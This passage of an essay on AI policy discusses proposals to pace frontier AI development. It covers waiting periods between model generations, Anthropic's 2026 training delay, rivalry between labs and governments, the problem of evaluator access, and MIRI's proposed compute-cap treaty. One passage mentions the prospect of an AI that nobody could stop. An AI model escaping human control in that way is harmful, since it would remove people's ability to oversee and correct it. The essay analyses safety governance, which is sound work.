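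The difference between 14 and 90 days is larger than it looks. On the accelerating curve with d at 0.5, eight doublings of capability take 384 days. Suppose each doubling needs a new model, and researchers have to wait before they use it. The last column shows how much capability would grow during an 84-day response lag if it kept doubling at the pace of the eighth doubling.

| Waiting period | Time for eight doublings | Length of the eighth doubling | Growth during an 84-day lag |
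|---|---|---|---|
| None | 384 days | 11 days | About 200 times |
| 14 days | 496 days | 25 days | 10 times |
| 60 days | 864 days | 71 days | 2.3 times |
| 90 days | 1,104 days | 101 days | 1.8 times |

A 90-day wait would keep progress close to its present pace, which existing institutions can just about follow, but a 14-day wait would still leave them far behind. In practice, both would slow progress less than that, because older models could continue the research during the wait and one new model might bring several doublings. Amodei would exempt safety research, so someone would also have to decide what qualifies.

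Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models led to an AI that nobody could stop, six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, also considers the proposed waits too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal regulations are in place.

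The pauses of 2026 show that delays of a few weeks are possible. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff into security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that people can use extra time well, though the figure is the company's own and doesn't show how serious the issues were. Fortune reports that earlier in the year Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials examined its capabilities. So the US government can already hold back a product quickly, but a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, where a takeoff would probably begin.

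### Rivalry and enforcement

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the main obstacle to slowing down. Leaders of the top AI companies increasingly think that progress may have to slow, but none of their companies can safely slow down alone. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals carried on might lose customers and staff, and the takeoff would happen anyway. Häggström criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer wait without guarantees from competitors. Häggström and Mowshowitz support "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", under which a company would stop regardless of what its rivals did.

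A possible way out is for each company to promise to slow down for as long as the others do. Each would have to know that the others were complying. Evaluators inside the companies, like the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, are there partly to check this. However, Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

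Governments are rivals too. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states see AI as a route to military dominance, so voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the race. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The essay also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

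Amodei's plan partly has that effect. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. A country that is six months ahead can delay by up to six months without falling behind. But it can use that time only once, and the export limits that protect the lead give China a reason to refuse a joint agreement. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough that China is not a strong objection to a pause.

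Even a binding law might be weak in practice. Mowshowitz worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so regulators might approve dangerous projects. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of Amodei's ideas but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has lobbied for would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams quotes all three views.

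A treaty could in principle deal with rival companies and rival governments together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, has proposed one that would cap the computing power used to train a model, put large collections of chips under international monitoring and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability to caps on computing power. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capability, but a fixed cap would allow more capable models as algorithms improved, which is a good reason to restrict research as well. The research restrictions would be the hardest part to enforce, since a few people could work on a better algorithm in an ordinary office without anything for inspectors to count.
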